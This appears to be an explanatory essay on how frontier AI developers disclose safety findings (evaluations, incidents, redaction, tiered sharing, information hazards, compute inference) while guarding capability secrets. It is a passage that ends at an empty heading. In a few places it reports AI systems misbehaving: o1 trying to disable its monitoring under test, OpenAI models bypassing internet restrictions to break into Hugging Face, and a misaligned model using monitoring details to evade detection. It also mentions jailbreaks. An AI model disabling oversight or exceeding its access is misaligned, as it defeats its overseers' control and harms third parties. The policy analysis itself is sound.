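# Sharing AI safety findings without giving away capability secrets

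## What AI developers know about risk and why they withhold some of it

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, usually know more about the dangers of those models than anyone outside because they test the models before release, monitor their use, and attack their own safeguards to find weaknesses. A *safety finding* is anything a developer or an evaluator learns that bears on the risk from an AI system. Developers publish many of their findings in a *system card*, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Some also write a *risk report*, which assesses the risk their models pose and gives the reasoning behind that assessment, often in a full version for a few readers and a shorter one for everyone else. Findings left out of these documents stay inside the company or go to outsiders who have agreed to keep them confidential.

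### The findings

Most safety findings are evaluation results, incidents, or measurements of safeguards.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran one on OpenAI's 2024 model o1. The testers led o1 to believe that someone was monitoring its actions and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time, according to the o1 system card, as quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the state's governor.

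An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have caused harm by acting against its developer's intent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious incident in which OpenAI models undergoing internal testing bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

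A *safeguard* is a measure to prevent harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, running a classifier that screens conversations for misuse, or monitoring what the model does. Developers measure safeguards mostly by attacking them. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its protections. In 2026 it built an automated attacker and compared it with the outsiders who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that the company met its goal of matching or beating everything that hundreds of participants could find.

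### Who needs them, and for what

The public decides whether to use a product and what rules to demand for it. The California report uses tobacco to show how badly these decisions can go when only the industry holds the evidence. Cigarette companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first American regulation, in 1966, required one line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The report favours publication over private briefings in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm.

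Governments need to know what AI developers do so that they can buy AI systems and write and enforce rules for them. They also need warning of dangerous new capabilities. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone asked developers to report capability tests and compute (the processing power used in training), ideally a month before training begins and again a month before release. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that national security specialists can call for further tests or restrictions when they receive a report of a new biological or cyber capability. Where sharing is voluntary, governments may not get this information. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest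 model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

AI developers can use each other's safety findings to decide what to defend against. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so one company's finding can be an urgent warning to others. Developers can also use these findings to revise their emergency plans or the checks they run on customers.

Outside scientists can judge a developer's conclusion only if they can see the evidence for it. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* cites an independent analyst who looked at the multiple-choice biology tests OpenAI published for o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

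Few developers have made definite promises about what they will share with governments and peers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them on whether they had firmly committed to share specified information with these groups. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, while seven of the twelve scored 25% or less.

The secrecy is fairly recent. AI companies used to routinely publish the compute and design details of their large models, but OpenAI withheld them for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Governments then began pressing for more disclosure. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 agreed to be transparent with the public and to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. California has since required some disclosure by law. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic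 and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have.

### Three reasons for withholding

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping part of the company's safety evidence private: malicious actors could exploit some of it, and other parts, such as details of compute and training, have commercial value. The first reason covers two separate risks, because malicious actors might use the evidence to harm the wider world or to attack the developer's own defences. A developer can therefore have three reasons to withhold evidence, and any one of them can apply without the others.

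The commercial reason for withholding information is to protect *capability secrets*, non-public knowledge that would help another developer build a stronger model, such as training methods, data or compute use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that even saying which family an internal model belongs to may alert competitors to a new training run well before release. They add that rivals who see a company move compute towards internal use may feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. If a slower race is in the public interest, then this kind of secrecy is partly in the public interest too. In 2026, Anthropic cited the acceleration of other developers as a reason for redacting most of the evidence that evaluators had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration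 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

The second reason developers withhold information is to prevent misuse. Safety testing produces *hazardous information* as a by-product, meaning knowledge that would help someone cause harm, such as a weapon-relevant protocol or a working attack. If testers ask a model how to synthesise a dangerous pathogen and it succeeds, the test transcript contains the answer.

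The third reason for withholding information is the security of the developer's own systems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists filter thresholds, classifier weights and safety training data among the details that evaluators could use for closer testing, and warns that leaks of these details would help attackers. A misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could also use a description of how it is monitored to avoid being caught.

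These reasons call for different remedies because the reader who could do harm differs in each case. Revealing a training method does harm if a competitor learns it, but a regulator that can keep it secret has no model to improve with it. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose sending architecture, data and training techniques to government alone, and sharing incidents and test results with other developers and independent experts as well. Delaying publication also helps. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving auditors and regulators the facts about a model's family first and publishing them after a short delay.

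Delaying the release of a weapon protocol does little to reduce the risk, because the protocol may be as dangerous in five years as it is today. Giving it only to a public body doesn't make it safe either, since every additional holder could leak it. Kolt and colleagues therefore allow for disclosing dangerous capabilities to some government bodies and not others, with a biosecurity agency as the natural recipient for biology. Most of the people who must act on such a finding can do so without seeing the protocol, as long as they know that the model produced one and that someone competent checked it.

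A competitor is the worst possible recipient of a training method, but it may be one of the best recipients of a jailbreak, since the same prompt may get past the safeguards on its own models. The developer can also often fix the weakness, and describing it is much less dangerous after that, at least if other companies have fixed it too.

If a developer withholds a passage and says only that it is "sensitive," readers cannot tell who could safely have seen it, so they do not have enough information to judge the decision.

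Developers also have reasons for withholding information that protect only themselves. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits, and add that a duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously. These obstacles are real, but they are poor reasons to cut material from a document. They can be addressed with other tools, such as reports that do not name the developer or legal protection for those who report. Charnock and colleagues, in *Embedded Assessments*, want evaluators to keep editorial control over their reports so that a developer cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

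### Why safety and capability facts are hard to separate

The same fact is often both a safety finding and a capability secret, so a developer can't publish one and withhold the other. A person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what others need to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

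Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how their internal models score on benchmarks such as RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, because outsiders could take a jump in scores as a warning that AI is beginning to automate AI research. But competitors could learn from the same scores how far ahead the company is and what level of performance is within reach. Evaluators therefore handle such scores carefully. METR (2026) puts the capabilities of unreleased models in its most restricted class of information, which only the researchers directly involved may see, and they refer to the models by code name.

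Written proposals also have trouble separating safety findings from capability secrets. In the biology appendix to their reporting scheme, Kolt and colleagues reserve evaluations of a model's biological science capabilities, including experimental design and laboratory know-how, for governments. Evaluations of biological risk also go to other developers and outside experts. But a model that can guide someone through the synthesis of a controlled agent has laboratory know-how, so an evaluation of that ability fits both categories. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap and do not define them precisely enough to separate them.

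A second difficulty comes from *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance in an evaluation. A low score on a weapons test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, so careful readers will want to know what they did. But a description of effective elicitation also shows others how to get more out of a model, and if the task is dangerous, the description may itself be hazardous information.

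Alignment training shapes a model's behaviour towards what its developer intends. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers, can make it less willing to help with a crime. It also makes the model better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. So Kolt and colleagues count state-of-the-art alignment techniques as both a capability and a mitigation, and leave open whether competitors should see them. Charnock and colleagues are less worried about disclosure, because describing alignment methods, unlike describing a monitoring system, will generally not expose a specific vulnerability. I see no real contradiction, since Kolt and colleagues are weighing commercial value while Charnock and colleagues are weighing security.

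The overlap has limits, and a developer that cites it for everything is overreaching. An incident report can describe the hazardous behaviour without touching on the model's architecture, training methods, compute or data. Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors for, and what it plans to do on seeing them
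- broadly, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

### The routes a finding can take

Full publication makes a finding available to everyone at once, including readers the developer would rather not inform. A major benefit is that people the developer would never have thought to consult can check the work.

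*Redaction* means removing part of a document before releasing it. A good redacted document includes a *redaction statement* describing what kind of material the developer removed, why, and whether the conclusions depend on it. Readers still have to take this statement on trust unless someone independent has seen the full text. METR (2025) reviewed the full text of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

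A developer can also open its systems or evidence to a *third-party evaluator*, an outside organisation that tests its models or reviews its evidence. This is a form of *structured access*, which lets outsiders use or inspect a system under set conditions without taking possession of it. Such access helps because outsiders can rarely confirm what a developer writes about its internal models, even in an unredacted report, without examining the models themselves.

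Developers can share findings confidentially with governments, or with other developers through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They can give different recipients different levels of detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the broad lessons of risk models widely and sharing detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies. Some thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and transfer less well to other settings.

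The last route is no disclosure. A developer can keep silent about a review or at least state that one took place. How much silence is tolerable depends on how the finding will be used. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies its full set of requirements only to claims that will inform decisions about deployment or governance, and holds exploratory research to a lower standard.

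A developer can share different parts of a finding with different recipients. After one of its models breaks into a computer system, the developer might publish the fact of the break-in and an outline of the cause, send the victim the details of the flaw, and show an evaluator the logs. Each recipient then gets only the part it needs, but outsiders can still use *mosaic inference*, which means working out a withheld fact by combining several published ones. For example, a competitor may be able to reconstruct an undisclosed training run from the date in an incident notice, a benchmark score, and a compute figure.

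## Working out what a disclosure would give away

A developer has to divide a finding up before it can send different parts to different readers. Most findings have four parts. The *conclusion* is the claim itself. The *supporting numbers* are the scores, rates and counts behind it. The *method* is how the testers got those numbers, including their elicitation. The *artefacts* are the prompts, transcripts, code and data that the work used or produced.

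In an invented example, a developer tests whether an unreleased model can break into simulated company networks. The developer concludes that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network without help. The numbers are 12 successes in 20 attempts, compared with 3 for the previous model. The method combines extra training on hacking exercises with a program that lets the model run tools and keep notes for hours. The artefacts are the transcripts, some of which contain working attacks on flaws in real software. Publishing everything would give those attacks to anyone, but the owners of small networks would get no warning if the developer published nothing.

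Splitting a disclosure into parts helps because each part is useful to different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make this point about AI papers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. A deep insight mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code mostly helps less skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. Trained model weights help people who cannot afford the training.

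### Four questions for each part

For each part, the developer should ask who could use it, what new things they could do with it, how soon they would have learned it anyway, and what readers lose if the developer withholds it.

A publication usually most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A state hacking unit may already have the attack in the transcript, and a complete novice may be unable to run it. The zone includes more novices if the publication contains ready-to-run attack code, and more experts if it contains an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had. Developers sometimes overlook weaker attackers when they argue that publication is harmless because some government could work out the finding alone.

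How much a disclosure helps these people depends on what else they need. Some publications contain everything required for an attack, but others are useless without money, equipment or know-how. In the example, the method is most useful to a rival developer with a strong model of its own, while the transcript is of some use to anyone with a laptop.

The developer should try to estimate, in months, how soon rivals will find the technique themselves. If they will find it within three months, withholding it delays them by three months at most. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that a result is safe to publish because another group is about to publish it, since every group can say this about every other. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

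How much readers lose when a developer withholds a finding depends on what they would have done with it. A warning is valuable if defenders did not already know of the problem and can realistically fix it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, so locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such flaws was normal in his own field, computer security. Withholding a safety finding also prevents readers from checking the developer's claims. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave such benefits out of their framework, which covers only misuse, so a developer that used it alone would withhold too much.

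For the invented break-in test, the answers might look like this:

| Part | Who could use it, and for what | How soon they would learn it anyway | What readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Attackers, to choose a promising line of attack | When the model comes out | The warning |
| Numbers | Rivals, to gauge the developer's lead | Soon after release | How reliable the ability is and how fast it is growing |
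| Method | Rivals, to build better agents; skilled attackers, to get more out of other models | Perhaps months | Grounds for judging whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Artefacts | Almost anyone, to attack unpatched systems | When someone else finds the flaws | The chance to check the scoring |

Given these answers, the developer could publish the conclusion and the success rates, outline the method, and report the flaws to the companies that can fix them. Only an evaluator would need the transcripts.

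When the answers are uncertain, there is a case for waiting. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that a developer can release a withheld fact later but cannot take back a published one. This is a strong argument for withholding artefacts but a much weaker one for withholding warnings, because a warning that arrives after the attack does little good and the developer cannot undo the delay.

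### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards both by how the information travels and by the harm it does. His typology has more than thirty entries, many of which have little to do with AI disclosure, such as the risk of spoiling a film.

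A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and is usually found in artefacts. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable reader can complete without the details. Methods often contain idea hazards. Bare conclusions can too, because proof that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. A rival that learns that some new kind of training worked knows where to spend its money, even if it knows nothing about how the training was done.

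An *attention hazard* comes from pointing something out, and it can arise even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search through countless options for a good one, and a document that singles out the best options shortens the search. Bostrom adds that the more defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A risk report that ranked pathogens by how much a model helped with each would therefore be hazardous even if it contained no protocols. A developer can usually avoid this by naming the category of threat and leaving out the ranking, much as the reporting scheme of Kolt and colleagues reserves some biology results for governments.

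Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, and that clumsy suppression often backfires. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A developer that has published a detail by mistake may therefore do better to leave it up than to remove it conspicuously.

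Two categories of harm matter here. Hazardous information creates *enemy hazards* by strengthening someone who means harm, while capability secrets create *competitiveness hazards* by strengthening a rival who may mean no harm. The loss of intellectual property is a special case of a competitiveness hazard. A developer that writes down which hazard it is worried about will find it harder to pass off a commercial worry as a public danger.

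Bostrom also points out that openness can discourage dissent, a drawback developers seldom mention. Researchers found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates voiced less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. A developer that published its internal safety debates word for word might likewise discourage disagreement. It can avoid this by publishing the decision, the reasons and the strongest objections without naming the participants.

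Bostrom's typology is a checklist of harms, and he does not try to estimate how common or serious each one is. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. He would publish more when the danger comes from partial information.

### Combining published facts

Checking each part of a finding separately can miss a danger that arises only when someone combines the parts with other published facts. Combining facts in this way is called mosaic inference, and a calculation with illustrative figures shows how it works.

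A developer wants to hide the training compute of its new model. Over a year, three facts come out separately. A data-centre partner announces that the developer has 20,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for training, of a type with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. An engineer mentions in a talk that the chips ran at 40% utilisation, meaning that they achieved 40% of their peak speed. An incident notice mentions that the training run lasted 40 days, or about 3.46 million seconds. A competitor multiplies them:

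20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3.46 million ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 operations

The competitor needs no special insight to do this. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give developers the same formula for estimating their own compute under the EU's AI Act, and allow an error of 30% either way. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

If the competitor also learned how many parameters (the values that training adjusts) this model has, it could estimate the size of the training data, even if the developer had published nothing about that data. For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of text in the training data). If the model had 200 billion parameters, dividing its training compute by six times that number would give about 23 trillion tokens.

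**Ranges.** If the incident notice had given the length of the run as "one to three months", the compute would lie between about 2.1 and 6.2 × 10^25, which is still a good estimate. Leaving out the utilisation would hide just as little, because outsiders know that large training runs usually manage between 20% and 60%. To hide the compute, a developer has to blur several facts at once, because the uncertainties multiply. If it gave the number of chips as 10,000 to 50,000, the length of the run as one to three months, and no utilisation, the compute could be anywhere from about 5 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^26, a 45-fold range. A reader could then no longer tell whether the model was above the EU threshold, but the developer could fix that by stating that it was.

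**Rounding.** Rounding a number hides little if it was already round. The three figures in the example have one significant figure each, and they still place the compute between about 1.6 and 4.4 × 10^25. Rounding the total works better, provided that nobody can calculate it from its factors. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI rounds more for some audiences than for others. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU, can request compute to two significant figures and training time in days. National authorities can get only the order of magnitude of the compute and a broad range for the time. But they can also get a range for the parameter count and the amount of data to one significant figure, so they can estimate the compute more closely. For a language model listed at 50 to 100 billion parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens, the six-times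 formula puts the compute between about 0.8 and 2.1 × 10^25.

Rounding can hide changes in compute from readers, since a model could use three times as much as its predecessor and have the same published figure. Developers should also state how they rounded. If "10^25" means the nearest power of ten, it covers everything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which includes models below the threshold.

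A developer could delay publishing the length of the training run until a year after release, when the model's compute would matter less to competitors. Historians and forecasters would lose little, but a regulator or analyst judging the model at release would lack the figure when it was most useful, unless the developer shared it privately. Delay also fails if someone else publishes the missing fact first.

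These measures work only if the developer knows what is already public. The person checking a new document needs a running list of published facts, including those from suppliers, job advertisements and conference talks, and should work out what a competitor could calculate by combining them with the new document. Defence officials have long dealt with the same problem, which they call classification by compilation.

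### How much does a capability leak matter?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that helping other developers build stronger models does harm. People who worry about the same dangers from AI disagree on how much harm this does.

One side would keep results private unless there is a reason to release them. The best-known statement of this policy is *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then working on the theory of alignment. In it, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it expected a specific safety benefit from publishing them.

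Soares favoured long delays before sharing research, mainly because nobody can tell in advance which insights will make AI more capable. He thought an alignment insight like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but never makes the calculation faster, would be safe to share. An insight like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, might speed up AI in ways that took years to appear. He also reported that MIRI's researchers thought more freely in closed sessions, where they did not have to worry about the consequences of each idea.

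This argument applies much better to theory than to safety findings. A developer can usually work out what a test score would reveal, and people are waiting to read finished results, unlike the half-formed ideas that MIRI was keeping private. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision was useful if only because it would show the field the effects of such a policy.

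Soares conceded that his worry mattered less if existing methods were already close to producing very powerful AI, because new theory would then have little time to influence them. Progress since then has come largely from the deep learning he was describing, which weakens the case for keeping alignment theory secret. There is now more reason to keep training techniques secret, because a rival with capable AI agents can test an idea quickly. A developer that sells general-purpose models in Europe can still be secretive by default towards the public, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from it and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

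Shevlane and Dafoe were concerned with misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics said secrecy was futile and defenders needed to study the model. Two master's students built and released their own version to prove the point. These arguments came from computer security, where they work because a company can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the patch to everyone automatically.

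Much AI misuse has no such patch. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. Detection also has limits. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news, the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security.

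The dangers that developers now test for most carefully include some that can be fixed before publication and some that may not be. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the victim could close the holes they had used, so the old practice of warning the victim first and publishing later works well for that kind of finding. It works badly for biology, because there may be no vaccine or treatment to release. Withholding code also protects less than it used to, because a reader who could not have turned a paper into working code in 2020 can now ask a model to do it. A developer that publishes a method without the code should therefore assume that many readers can write the code themselves.

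The main argument for openness comes from *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, results and observations of what AI agents do well and badly. He even wanted them to share small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

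Christiano expected much of the danger over the following few years to come from surprise. Developers that underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and governments act when they can see that a capability is dangerous. He also thought the people advancing AI would learn the least from published results, because they already had an intuitive sense of the models, while policymakers and other outsiders would learn the most.

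Two of his other reasons for thinking that acceleration does less harm than people fear concern timing. The first is that progress today uses up easy improvements that would otherwise be made later, so some of the lost time is recovered. For work on AI agents, he guessed that speeding up by one day now would return half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9. The second is that later time is more valuable, because researchers and governments do more about risk when powerful systems are in front of them. He put a later day at about twice the value of a present one for technical work, and higher for policy. Half a day recovered at twice the value would make up for the day lost, but if no time is recovered, the whole day is lost.

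Both numbers look less favourable now. Christiano's point about easy improvements applied to a time when companies spent billions on larger models and comparatively little on agents. Agents have since become a main focus of the industry, so a leak today probably gives back less time later. And if the period when time is most valuable has already begun, losing a day now does about as much harm as losing one later. He also expected agents to become about as useful as people before they seriously gamed their goals, and the Hugging Face break-in counts against the idea that agents are an unusually safe kind of AI. His argument about surprise has held up better, because governments cannot prepare for what they do not know about, and their preparation matters more now.

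Wasil and colleagues worry that publishing to everyone helps careless developers too, even if they are only one in ten, and that having more companies close to the front pressures all of them to cut corners. They acknowledge that this argument depends on the leaders being fairly responsible. If the leaders are careless, secrecy protects them and hides the evidence of their carelessness.

People disagree less about sharing some parts of a finding than others. When ARC Evals published its work on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts, the details of its agents and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought it should eventually share much more of this, but the published version still gave readers the conclusions. Measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research are the hardest findings to split into parts to share and parts to withhold,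 because the same figures serve as a warning to governments and as information for competitors. Anthropic redacted such evidence in 2026, saying it could accelerate other developers, but that is a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator or evaluator that can keep it confidential.

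## Publishing evaluation results

Most of an evaluation report is safe to publish, and a developer can usually cut the sensitive details without losing the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the list to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring, before the list existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one company had published some of the recommended information. A company that leaves out something its rivals publish without trouble is probably not protecting a secret. But each company had left out different things, and Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting those it met only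 partly.

### The test

The question a test is meant to answer is the easiest part to publish. Readers need it to understand what a score of 70% measures, and a question like "Can the model help a novice work out why a virology experiment failed?" gives an attacker almost nothing. The wording becomes sensitive only when it is specific enough to name the hazard.

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, how, and what the AI would add. It is normally safe to publish the type of attacker, their resources, the broad kind of weapon and the obstacle the model might remove. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, and their main obstacle is specialised laboratory technique. A full threat model that names the pathogen and lists the steps is much closer to a plan. Without any threat model,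 readers cannot judge whether the test is relevant. For example, a quiz on textbook facts would do little to measure the risk from attackers who lack laboratory skill.

Readers also need to know which version of the model the developer tested, whether customers got that version, and which safeguards were on. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a low score means the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. If the tested version was weaker than the one on sale, the developer should estimate the difference. All of this is safe to publish once the model is released. Before then, a developer might describe the model only as "unreleased" to avoid alerting rivals.

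On task design, a developer can usually publish the number of questions, their format, who wrote the answers and who did the grading. The format can change the result. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% when each question had one correct answer to pick. When the test's makers later ran it in their recommended format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. The grader matters too, because automated graders tend to favour models from their own family.

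One example question often explains a test better than a long description. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", but Reed and colleagues could not tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. None of the three companies published an example from any of its tests. A developer can black out the name of a virus in a question and still show how hard the question is.

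The full set of questions should usually stay private, even when the questions are harmless. Developers train models on text from the web, so a later model may have seen a published question and its answer. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but 20 questions have leaked and it has memorised their answers. It will get those 20 right and half of the other 80, and score 60% instead of 50%. In a test of dangerous abilities, a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its overseers, a leak can make it look safer, because the model may have learned what the testers want to see.

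Testing a model on new questions can help reveal whether answers to the old ones had leaked. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, OpenAI's model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt from software flaws of the previous three months. The old answers may have leaked, or the new flaws may be harder, but in either case the 100% score had stopped being informative. A developer should publish the age of its questions and say whether they have ever been public and whether it searched its training data for them.

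### The result

Readers need to know how testers tried to draw out a model's capabilities before they can trust a low score, but none of the three companies fully described this elicitation. A developer can safely publish how many hours the testers spent, how many attempts the model had, what kinds of tools it could use, and whether the testers gave it extra training or removed its refusals. The developer can withhold the prompts, the training data and the code that runs the agent, which are the parts a rival or an attacker could reuse.

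A lab should also publish the model's score before and after testers tried to raise it. If the last week of effort added nothing, the testers may have come close to the model's limit. If the score was still climbing, someone with more time will probably do better. Rivals learn from these two numbers that the effort raised the score, but not how to repeat it.

Overall scores are normally safe to publish, along with the number of runs and the margin of error. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of about ten points either way, so a rise from 57% to 60% between two models may be chance. Breakdowns by topic are riskier because drawing attention to particular topics can itself increase risk (an attention hazard). Scores on AI research tasks are sensitive for the commercial reasons raised in the dispute over Anthropic's measurements in 2026.

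A human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, is almost always safe to publish. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how dangerous the model was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. This comparison also needed a caveat, because the experts had taken a harder format of the virology test than the model. Readers therefore need to know who the people were (though not their names), how the developer recruited them, and whether they took the same test as the model under the same conditions.

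A threshold is the result that would change the developer's decision. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In their sample text, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a higher score calls for more testing. Unless a developer publishes its threshold in advance, readers cannot rule out that it changed the threshold after seeing the result.

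Thresholds seldom contain hazardous information. OpenAI, for example, publishes its definition of the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Outsiders could compare later test results with the published definition.

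Developers should publish an evaluation's conclusion in nearly every case, along with the tests that most influenced it and any serious disagreement about how to interpret them. They should also state what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong, which none of the three companies did in concrete terms. The main exception is a conclusion that would lead attackers to an unfixed weakness, which the developer should delay publishing until the weakness is fixed.

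McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers let an independent body, such as a government AI institute, see the details that have to stay private, and print a statement from that body in the report. Their grading scheme gives credit for this, so a developer can get a good grade without publishing those details.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025, gives the big developers' own view of where to draw these lines for biology. It sorts information into three tiers by audience. An asterisk marks items that may move to another tier depending on the results.

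| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; field of biology; outline of methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Complete threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; outline of elicitation\* |
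| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

A model's name is normally public, unless the test has found an exploitable weakness in the model that could greatly increase biological risk. The Forum would let information about a weakness be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The fact that some model has a weakness can go to Tier 2 immediately if the model's name and the method are left out. Training data stays in Tier 3, but a developer may tell the public that it left out certain data, such as virology papers.

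Many of the Forum's experts wanted elicitation in Tier 1, but not enough of them agreed, so it went into Tier 2. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles such as the use of tools. This would be enough for most readers if the developer also published the scores before and after elicitation.

Some of the experts wanted developers to be more open about everything when they claim that a model *lacks* an ability. The details of such a test are less likely to be dangerous, and outsiders need them to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. That makes sense for transcripts and methods, but the public would know least about the most dangerous models if researchers also withheld scores, baselines and limitations. Withholding them might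 not keep the secret either, because readers who know the policy could take an unusually short report as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold.

The tiers also mix commercial reasons with safety reasons. Detailed methods can be in Tier 2 because they are hazardous or because they are proprietary, and training data is in Tier 3 for both reasons. So a developer that uses the tiers should still say why it left out each item.

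### Two results on dangerous subjects

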